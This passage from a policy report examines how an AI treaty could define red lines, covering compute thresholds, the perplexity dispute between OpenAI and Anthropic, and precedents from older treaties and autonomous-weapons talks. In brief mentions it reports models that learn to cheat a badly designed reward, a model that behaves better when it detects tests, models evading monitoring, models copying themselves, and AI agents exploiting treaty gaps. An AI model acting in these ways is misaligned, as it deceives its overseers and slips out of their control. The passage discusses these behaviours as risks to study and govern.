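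But the EU's members had agreed long before to obey a common court and to let a majority of governments outvote the rest. Older protocols to the EU treaties exempt Ireland and Denmark from parts of Article 5 that concern police work. Other members had to accept the article even if they disliked part of it, whereas the United States or China can refuse to join any AI treaty. Article 5 also deals with how people use AI rather than what a model can do. The closest legal precedents for red lines on capabilities are the three state laws, which let developers set the capability thresholds.

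## Keeping a definition valid while the technology changes

California, New York and Illinois all wrote a threshold of 10²⁶ operations into their AI safety laws. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer operations than this, including some that pushed the frontier of AI capability. He argued that a 10²⁶ threshold alone could therefore miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Little more than a year after California adopted it, this precise threshold no longer reliably picked out the models that legislators were worried about.

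backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because dangerous training may soon fit on clusters too small for anyone to watch. A reply there adds a caution: "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶.

### How a compute threshold ages

Developers keep finding better data, model designs and training methods, so they need fewer operations to reach the same ability. If the number needed falls threefold a year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, three years later. The best-known measurement, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is close to that rate. The paper estimated that the compute needed to predict text at a fixed level of skill halved about every eight months between 2012 and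 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

| Compute requirement halves every | Fall per year | What 10²⁶ FLOP becomes after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 6.8 × 10²³ |

That estimate stops in 2023, and the current rate is probably higher. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's models have improved at text prediction about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Bigger training runs can also cause such a jump, so it does not directly measure how fast efficiency is improving.

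Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. At the eight-month rate, such a tenfold cut would offset about 27 months of progress, after which regulators would need to cut the threshold again.

Developers can also make a model more capable without a larger training run, since, as Daley points out, reasoning models can gain new capabilities from extra compute during use. On a hard school mathematics exam, giving such a model 100 times more compute per question typically raises its score from about 20 to 80 percent. A model that was below a danger line when a regulator tested it could therefore cross the line later because a customer paid for more chips.

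Training has also changed. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from a score. Lambert (2026) says in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that reinforcement learning now generally uses more compute than pretraining. In his example, developers pretrained a model called Beam on 6,144 chips for under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips of the same type for four weeks. A rule that counted only pretraining would miss more than 60 percent of that chip time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses on pretraining but says that negotiators may later have to cover the other stages.

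Lambert also describes a method, used in DeepSeek V4 and recent GPT models, in which developers train several specialist "teacher" models and transfer their skills to a single "student". A large model can teach a small one in the same way. If training the teacher took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and training the student took 10²⁴, the student might acquire much of a dangerous skill while staying far below the threshold. A drafter could address this by counting the teacher's compute toward the student's total, but an inspector would then need to know where every small model's training data came from.

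### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure based on how well a model predicts text. Suppose a passage continues with four words to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that the "surprisal" of each word is −log₂ of its probability, which gives 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits. The average, 1.5 bits, is the model's loss. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss, or about 2.8, so the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.8 equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 1 bit and a perplexity of 2.

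On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory of the Global Call, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a good predictor. He concluded that developers should compare perplexity across companies and base shared safety standards on it. He published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. OpenAI's best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 0.761 and an unreleased model scored 0.732, where lower is better.

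Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68, but says he does not know what they will be. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone.

Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. A perplexity score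 also does not show how a model compares with people. Somebody would have to work out which abilities appear at which score, and so far researchers have learned this only after models reached those scores.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the reply, gives the figures behind his main objection, that loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning:

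| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The capability score combines many benchmarks. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly everything the company achieved in that time.

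Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same effect in 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. If that held for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a perplexity limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, though it might still be worth having.

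Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can easily make its perplexity look worse. It could change the last phase of pretraining or the training objective, and the finished product might be just as good. Customers do not pay for low perplexity, but a company that made its model score badly on ability tests would have to sell a worse product or lie. This is a good argument about companies, but it is weaker for a treaty, because a military laboratory has no customers to lose and could hide its model's abilities in either kind of test.

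Perplexity also depends on how a developer splits text into pieces called tokens. If a word carries 3 bits of surprise, a model that treats it as one token scores 3 bits per token, while an equally good model that splits it in two scores 1.5. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so their raw scores are not comparable. Negotiators could solve this by measuring surprise per character. Ivanov easily made a similar correction, but only because he could run the models himself.

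Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because one badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic's audits found less misaligned behaviour in the much larger Fable 5.2, which scored 2.67, than in the small Haiku 5.5, which scored 3.19. He treats this comparison as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at detecting tests, which may be why it behaved better.

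The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki wanted limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add scores for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports how much of the company's research is done by AI. Using several imperfect measures makes cheating harder than relying on one, but it also gives governments more measurements to dispute.

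### How states update older treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. This general-purpose criterion bans items by their purpose instead of by a list or technical description, so it covers an organism designed with AI in 2026 as well as it covered anthrax in 1972. The rule needs no updates that a state could block, but an accused state can always insist that its purpose was peaceful.

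The equivalent for AI would forbid anyone to train or use a system to design weapons of mass destruction, whatever the method or amount of compute. This wording would stay valid as the technology changes, and it suits most red lines on use. It works badly for red lines on behaviour, because a developer whose model learns to spread across other people's computers probably never intended that, and a general-purpose model always has many peaceful uses. For red lines on behaviour, a drafter would have to describe the forbidden result and a test for it, which would go out of date.

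The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 combines a general-purpose ban with schedules, which are lists of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Any party can propose a change to the schedules. If the executive council recommends the change and no party objects within 90 days, it normally binds everyone 180 days after notification. The whole process takes about a year, including the council's review. A single objection sends the proposal to the full conference, where two thirds of those voting can adopt it if consensus fails, so one state can delay a change but not veto it.

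The parties first changed the schedules after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The general ban already made it illegal to use the agent as a weapon, but the schedules did not list it. The new entries took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If the compute needed for a given AI ability halves every eight months, it would fall tenfold in that time. The design is still a good model for an AI treaty, which could put a general ban in the main text and the compute thresholds, standard test computers and maximum success rates in an annex.

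The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten limits through "adjustments". If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after notification and binds every party, including those that voted against it. No parliament has to ratify it. The original text only required the parties to halve their use of the main CFCs. In 1990 they agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996.

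Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol apply only to chemicals it already covers. Adding a new one takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Under an AI treaty with the same procedure, governments could quickly lower a limit on training compute. But if developers moved their effort to run-time compute, which the treaty did not mention, governments would have to ratify an amendment to limit it. The drafters should therefore list from the start every quantity that might matter, even if some of the limits are initially too high to affect anyone.

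Review conferences are the slowest method. Parties to the biological convention generally meet every five years and can record a shared understanding that the ban covers a new technology, but any one of them can block the final document. The chemical convention's reviews in 2018 and 2023 both ended without a final document. If compute requirements halve every eight months, they would fall about 180-fold in five years. A review could still settle what an AI treaty's general terms mean, but its thresholds need a faster method. Daley recommends short, revisable cycles of joint testing, which national agencies or unofficial groups could begin before any treaty exists.

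### When progress outruns the procedure

A treaty body can allow for progress by setting its limit at a tenth of the compute that a dangerous model needs today. If the compute needed halves every eight months, that margin lasts about 27 months, long enough for a one-year procedure like the one for chemical schedules. That procedure would fall behind if efficiency improved more than tenfold a year, and a six-month procedure like Montreal's would fall behind if it improved more than a hundredfold a year. No published measurement shows a sustained rate that high. But McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over more of the research on training methods.

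Log-perplexity, OpenAI's own measure, has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, according to Cotra and Denain. At that rate, the company would get from 0.732 to 0.70, the start of Pachocki's window, in about two and a half months, which is too short for any of the treaty procedures to complete one revision. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would have taken almost a year and a half.

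Governments could deal with this through a treaty that requires approval before anyone trains or uses a model beyond the tested range. Under a fixed threshold, developers may proceed until somebody updates the rule, so every delay favours them. If they needed approval first, a slow procedure would hold them up instead. MIRI's draft treaty works roughly this way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a much milder version, in which a company would wait some days before using a new internal model for AI research, so that evaluators could test it first. However, a government that wanted to hold back a rival's industry could keep voting against approval.

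There is therefore good reason to put a procedure for updating definitions in a treaty, but the fact that they go out of date is a poor reason to refuse to negotiate one. States joined the chemical convention and the Montreal Protocol knowing that the lists would need changing. But a procedure fast enough for AI would let other countries tighten a state's obligations without its consent. That would strengthen the political objection to a treaty, and the United States already rejects "centralized control" of the technology.

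## Treaties that were agreed with key terms left undefined

Negotiators who cannot agree on what a term means can also leave it undefined and sign the treaty anyway. Governments did this in treaties on outer space, climate and, in 2024, AI. A missing definition does not always stop a treaty, though it may matter much more in a ban than in a statement of aims.

### How deliberate vagueness works

Constructive ambiguity is deliberately vague wording that lets governments sign a treaty while they still disagree about what the text means. Each government can present its preferred reading to its parliament as the agreed one. Governments also get some immediate benefits, such as regular meetings or a public commitment to the treaty's aim, and postpone the argument until the science or the politics may have changed.

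The argument over what an undefined term means resumes when somebody has to apply it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the general rules for interpreting treaties. Interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and also consider how the parties have behaved since signing. Sometimes a court interprets the term, but more often the parties do, separately or at their regular conferences. That favours powerful states, because other states may come to accept the powerful states' conduct as the meaning of the treaty.

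Under the rule of thumb for signing, vagueness can help when each government is confident that its preferred reading will win. With good checks, the invented state signs if it expects to give up less than 7. It would give up 4 under a narrow reading of the ban and 12 under a broad one. If it assigns probability p to the narrow reading winning, it expects to give up 12 − 8p, so it signs when p is above 0.625. Two governments that want opposite readings can each be 70 percent confident of getting their way, so both sign, although their estimates cannot both be right.

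If every government interprets the term for itself, p is close to 1, but the rival has the same freedom. If the rival's loose reading cuts the gain from mutual restraint from 10 to 5, the result falls from +3 to −2, and the state refuses. Vagueness therefore works best when a state depends little on what its rival gives up.

### "Peaceful purposes" in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes" but does not define the phrase. American officials took "peaceful" to mean non-aggressive, which allows military activity, while Soviet officials took it to mean non-military. The Soviet Union proposed a declaration against spying from satellites in 1962 but dropped the idea a year later, by which time it had its own spy satellites.

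Later practice favoured the American reading. Both superpowers kept using satellites for military reconnaissance and communications, and few governments now argue that this breaks the treaty. The disagreement has mattered little on the Moon, because the same article specifically forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there.

The treaty also forbids states to "place in orbit around the Earth" any object carrying nuclear weapons. In November 1967, less than a month after it took effect, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a missile whose warhead would travel part of the way round an orbit before coming down. He said this would not break the treaty, since the warhead would never complete an orbit. American and Soviet negotiators did not agree to ban "fractional orbital missiles" until 1979, in the SALT II treaty,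 which never entered into force. No state is publicly known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit, although the treaty provides for no inspections there.

### The climate and ozone treaties

The objective of the 1992 climate convention is to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system". The text gives no temperature or greenhouse gas concentration at which interference becomes dangerous, so low-lying island states and oil exporters could both sign it. Fifty states ratified it within about 18 months.

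The parties did not agree on a temperature limit until 2010, when they decided in Cancún to keep warming below 2°C. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, they changed this to "well below" 2°C and promised to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. The International Court of Justice treated 1.5°C as their primary goal in an advisory opinion of July 2025. But a temperature limit does not determine how much any one country must cut its emissions, and under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own target.

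The ozone treaties began with equally loose wording. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised "appropriate measures" against the "adverse effects" of human changes to the ozone layer, and defined adverse effects as those that are significantly harmful. The convention limited no chemicals. The United States and several allies had wanted to restrict CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, and each side's proposal suited its own industry. The negotiators left the dispute to a later protocol. Thirty months later, in Montreal, they listed eight chemicals and set dates for reducing them, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

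| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Framework treaty | 1985 | 1992 |
| First binding limits | 1987, on eight chemicals | 1997, on six gases, for industrialised countries |
| Largest producers | Accepted the limits | The United States never ratified them, and China had no target |
| Result | Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the controlled chemicals | Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about two thirds since 1992 |

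More precise definitions do not explain this difference. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was as precise as the Montreal Protocol. It named the gases it covered and set percentage cuts from 1990 levels. Five months before governments adopted it, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that exempted developing countries from new commitments or seriously harmed the American economy.

Limiting CFCs to protect the ozone layer was much cheaper than limiting fossil fuels, which powered whole economies. A small number of companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. A fund set up in 1990 helped poorer countries with the cost. Frontier AI also has few producers, but governments expect far more from it than they did from CFCs, and in that respect it is closer to fossil fuels.

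### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's 46 members negotiated a framework convention on AI with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Japan and Mexico, and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. Russia, which the Council had expelled in 2022, and China did not take part.

Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the choice of a framework convention to a 2020 feasibility study. The study gave three reasons for it: detailed obligations might be premature, states would be more willing to bind themselves, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. The first is the technical explanation, but here it was a reason for a loose treaty rather than no treaty.

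The treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) contrasts such systems with simpler software that only follows rules written by people. A program that rejects every benefit claim from people above a fixed income would therefore not be AI, but one that has learned from old cases which claims look fraudulent would be. The drafters took the definition from the OECD, and a party may make it more specific in national law as long as this does not narrow the treaty's scope.

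Twenty states and the EU have signed a text containing this definition, which weakens Russia's objection in 2025 that countries have no shared understanding of AI. The definition does not address the other half of that objection, which was about "human control". It also needs less precision in this treaty, because the treaty's duties depend on harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and hardly at all on what an AI system can do.

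The treaty also requires its parties to protect "democratic institutions and processes", although the drafters acknowledge that the phrase has no agreed definition. Each party decides for itself whether a system "significantly" affects human rights.

The clause closest to a red line requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party decides which uses are incompatible and whether to ban them, and a party that does not consider a use incompatible does not have to assess a ban at all. If one country banned live face recognition at political protests and another decided that a judge's approval was enough of a safeguard, neither would breach this clause.

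The exemptions place several of the proposed red lines outside the treaty. A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, provided those activities respect international law and the party's own democratic institutions. The treaty covers ordinary police work but not national defence, so it excludes nuclear command and autonomous weapons. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exemption would probably cover a model that copied itself inside a developer's laboratory.

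Governments also weakened the text as they negotiated. According to Stoyanova, the early drafts covered public and private actors, but negotiators removed direct regulation of companies in July 2023. The final text lets each party choose between applying the treaty's principles to companies and taking "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU will rely on its AI Act.

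The rule on disclosure changed in a similar way. The July 2023 draft gave everyone "the right to know that one is interacting with an AI system", unless this was obvious. The final version only requires parties to "seek to ensure" that people are notified, "as appropriate for the context". Undisclosed impersonation is one of the easiest red lines to define, and the negotiators already had a fairly clear draft rule. They seem to have chosen the vaguer duty because some governments did not want the stronger one. Nobody outside the talks can confirm this, because the Council keeps the positions of individual states confidential. Campaign groups blamed the weaker safeguards on the involvement of non-members such as the United States.

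The treaty creates no inspectorate or court. Parties report on what they have done, set up their own oversight bodies and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

It is also not yet in force, so it binds nobody. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU, which is not a member state, ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and no other ratification. Four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. If they all did so in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

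More than two years after the AI convention opened for signature, no state had ratified it. The climate convention had entered into force within that much time. The AI convention shows that governments can agree on a legal definition of AI while leaving other terms undefined. It is poor evidence that they would accept a prohibition, because it does not require any party to ban a specific use of AI, and its signatories have still been slow to ratify it.

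### Manheim's argument and the pandemic agreement

David Manheim, a policy researcher, argues from the history of treaties that "what exactly would it say?" is a bad objection to negotiating one on AI. In his view, countries that largely share a clear goal work out the rules by negotiating. For AI, the goal would be that nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe. Negotiators would decide which chips to track, where to set the limits and which countries must join first, and they could leave some of these questions open even when they signed. His main precedent is nuclear weapons. Governments wanted to avoid nuclear war, and over several decades they wrote separate treaties on testing, the spread of weapons and missiles.

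The drafting of the Council of Europe's convention fits this account. The draft in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows that negotiators were still choosing between wordings for the preamble in December 2023. Under one option, AI was to be lawful, ethical, accountable, safe and transparent, and another added explainability and technical robustness. The final text replaced these lists with "trustworthiness".

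Manheim gives his own counterexample, the pandemic agreement that members of the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed in 2021 and adopted in May 2025. He thinks it has no real commitments because governments never agreed on what it was for. Some wanted vaccines distributed fairly, while others cared more about supply chains, animal health or money for health systems. The text leaves each country in charge of its own health policy.

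His verdict is slightly too harsh, because the agreement does set a target: participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, with at least 10 percent as a donation. But governments left the terms to a later annex. They postponed the obligation even though they had a number, which supports his view that disagreement about the purpose did more damage than missing details.

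It is hard to know beforehand whether governments share a goal. In 2021 they all wanted to prevent another pandemic, which probably looked like a shared goal too. "No unsafe superintelligence" could turn out the same way, because much of the dispute is over what counts as "unsafe". Manheim relies on experts' agreement that the risk is real, but governments have to sign the treaty, and American officials have dismissed such risks as "speculative".

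A shared goal may not be enough either. Almost every state accepted the aim of the climate convention, but emissions kept rising. Manheim also mentions the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic weapons under international control. The Soviet Union made a counterproposal with the same aim, but it wanted the American bombs destroyed first, while the United States wanted controls in place before it gave them up. The world had no treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons until 1968.

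Manheim is right that governments can start talks without knowing the details, but this does not show that the talks would succeed. He also assumes that verification is possible, so he addresses only the part of the technical explanation that concerns undefined terms.

### Why vagueness suits a ban less well

A government that interprets a treaty's vague aim loosely still attends meetings and files reports, and others can press it to do more. But a vague ban lets a government continue the prohibited activity under a loose interpretation while more careful governments stop. For example, the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 renounced war "as an instrument of national policy" without defining war. Japan, an original signatory, invaded Manchuria three years later, called the invasion an "incident" and never declared war.

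The Montreal Protocol's precise ban made violations easier to identify. It required countries to stop making a chemical called CFC-11 for nearly all uses by 2010. When scientists found that CFC-11 emissions had risen after 2012 and traced much of the increase to eastern China, there was little room to argue about whether new production was allowed. China tightened its enforcement, and emissions fell again. The scientists needed a way to measure the gas, but their measurements would have settled much less if the protocol had only banned "harmful" chemicals.

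Advanced AI could make loopholes easier to exploit. The article *Treaty-Following AI* warns that AI agents might use gaps in a treaty with or without orders from their government. It proposes agents that refuse any instruction that would violate a chosen treaty. But such an agent would need to know what the treaty means, and two governments that signed because they read a term differently would want their agents to read it differently too. The article considers special arbitration bodies to settle these questions, but to create one, the governments would have to give up some of the freedom that made the vague term attractive.

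A government that intends to honour a ban on AI that can "significantly" improve itself has good reason to insist on defining "significantly" before signing. A framework convention on AI would not need that definition and could be worded as loosely as the 1985 ozone convention. Opening negotiations, the campaign's minimum for 2026, required even less precision. The United States and Russia belong to the ozone and space treaties, so they have accepted terms this vague before. These precedents make the lack of definitions a weak explanation for their failure to start talks on AI.

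## Autonomous weapons: states agreed a definition and still refused treaty negotiations

In September 2026, the governments that discuss autonomous weapons at the UN agreed on a description of such a weapon. Eleven weeks later they met to decide whether to negotiate a treaty, and Russia and the United States would not agree to negotiations. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the claim that undefined terms blocked a treaty, because governments had settled much of the disagreement over definitions while the forum and its rules stayed the same.

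States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties. Its detailed rules are in protocols on particular weapons, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

### Twelve years without an agreed definition

CCW parties began discussing lethal autonomous weapons in 2014. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. For years, its members disagreed about what counted as such a weapon. The Pentagon's 2012 definition covered any weapon that could select and attack targets by itself once someone had activated it, so a ban based on it might have outlawed air-defence systems that armies already relied on. Britain reserved the term for machines able to understand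 a commander's broader intent. Nobody had built such a machine, so a ban based on the British definition would not have required armies to give up any weapons at the time.

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, wrote in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that the lack of an agreed definition had hampered the talks. But he also noted that in 2019 the parties had agreed, without a definition, that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use force.

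The United States, Russia and India called treaty negotiations premature in these years, and missing definitions were only part of their case. In a November 2017 working paper, Russia described the lack of working examples of autonomous weapons as the main problem in the talks. This is close to a complaint about definitions, since it is hard to define a weapon that nobody has built. The United States also made an argument that an agreed definition would not have answered. In a 2018 paper on the technology's humanitarian benefits, it argued that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians.

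According to Stop Killer Robots, a majority of states already wanted a binding instrument in 2018, but the expert group agreed only to keep exploring options. Kahn reported in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (2021) that the opponents at the December 2021 review conference included the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel. Human Rights Watch (2022) blamed the deadlock on the lack of a common purpose, reliance on consensus, the absence of deadlines and threats to exclude some participants. It did not list definitions as a cause, although as a campaigner for a treaty it had a reason to play them down.

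In 2023 the parties told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase postponed the question of whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, then revised a draft from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later the number had grown to 76, including 70 parties to the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Better wording may have helped persuade some of these countries, though not the opponents.

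### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The expert group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 contains the definition, which the group calls a "characterization". Earlier versions appear in a report by the Congressional Research Service (2025), in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) and in a working paper by Sari (2026), so readers can see what changed.

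| Words in paragraph 25 | What they mean | Earlier wording |
|---|---|---|
| "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" | The system need not be one machine. A drone, a separate camera and a computer on the ground could count together. | "Integrated combination" in November 2024, then "functionally integrated" in later drafts |
| "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | The system can find a possible target, choose it and attack it. | "Identify and/or select" in November 2024, so one of the first two steps was enough |
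| "in a way that results in loss of life" | The attack kills someone. | Not in the drafts of December 2025 and early summer 2026 |
| "without intervention by a human being operating the system" | No operator steps in while the system does this. | Almost the same |

Before the group adopted the paragraph, In den Bosch put several interpretations on record, which the United Nations preserved in an automatic transcript. The definition depends on what a system can do. Some delegations wanted it to depend on what the system was designed to do or on its primary function, but the group did not accept this. A ship's gun built to shoot down missiles would therefore seem to count if it could also shoot down a crewed aircraft by itself.

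Another sub-paragraph deals with targets that people have chosen. Suppose an officer picks out a particular column of tanks and launches a missile that selects which of them to hit. On the chair's reading, a person has determined a "specific group of targets", so the system would apparently fall outside the definition. If the officer instead sets the missile to attack any tank it finds in a valley, the system itself determines which objects belong to the category, and the definition covers it.

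The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and wants a treaty, had called the July draft of paragraph 25 "a workable and principled definition" and warned governments not to weaken it or reduce its scope (ICRC, 2026).

### What the definition leaves unresolved

The international lawyer Aurel Sari says the final changes made the paragraph easier to accept but less exact. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), he calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough and the definition a mixed success.

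Sari objects mainly to the phrase "operating together". A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. Under the older wording, the station was not part of the weapon system because it was not functionally integrated with the missiles. The new wording makes this less certain. In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and avoided terms that delegates might understand differently, but Sari doubts that the two are equivalent.

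The problem is greater in a network. One sensor may detect a possible target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever weapon is closest may attack. A minute later, different machines may do each job, so nobody can say in advance which combination of machines is the autonomous weapon.

The word "capable" widens the definition further. Read literally, the definition might cover a sensor that could help aim a weapon but never has. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review whether new weapons are lawful, and they might have to extend those reviews to equipment that is not a weapon. Sari doesn't think such breadth is necessarily a flaw, but he says it is unclear whether governments intended it.

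These gaps are real, but the group replaced narrower wording, "functionally integrated", that would have excluded the weather station. The chair preferred a phrase that delegations were less likely to dispute. The remaining vagueness therefore comes partly from the effort to reach consensus, and it does not show that a more exact definition was impossible.

### What the chair cut, and what governments reserved

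The clearest record of a deletion comes from Thursday 3 September, the day before the group adopted the report. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch explains that he removed the former paragraph 34 because some delegations could not accept the word "shall", which sounded like treaty language, and he thought that replacing it with "should" might weaken existing obligations. He suggested that future negotiations might return to the paragraph.

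Austria said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other issues. The ICRC had listed paragraph 34 of the July draft among the prohibitions, so the deletion probably removed a limit on making these weapons as well as using them. In den Bosch did not name the delegations that objected. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who covers the talks in a newsletter, blames the two countries for weakening the September report.

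The chair also shortened a later paragraph so that it would not interfere in countries' internal affairs. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss of paragraph 34. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum needed to move forward, and France and Canada were ready to accept it as it stood.

Several governments found the text easier to accept because it was not a treaty. France reminded the group that it had no mandate to negotiate one, and Portugal said this gave delegations "added room for flexibility". That weakens the test, because loose wording has fewer consequences for a government in a report than in a ban.

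Türkiye's statement on the last day shows most clearly that a state could agree on what these weapons are and still oppose a treaty. Türkiye was ready to join the consensus and accepted paragraph 25 as a description that did not limit future understandings. But it repeated its view that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument.

### From "negotiate" a protocol to "elaborate" an instrument

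To turn the September report into a treaty quickly, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year, as Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the review conference, then proposed a slower timetable of 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

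The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia began by blocking the agenda. A clear majority nevertheless supported a binding protocol by 2028 early in the week. Løvold's account makes it possible to follow how the proposal changed:

| When | What the proposed mandate would do |
|---|---|
| Start of the conference | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" either a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
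| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
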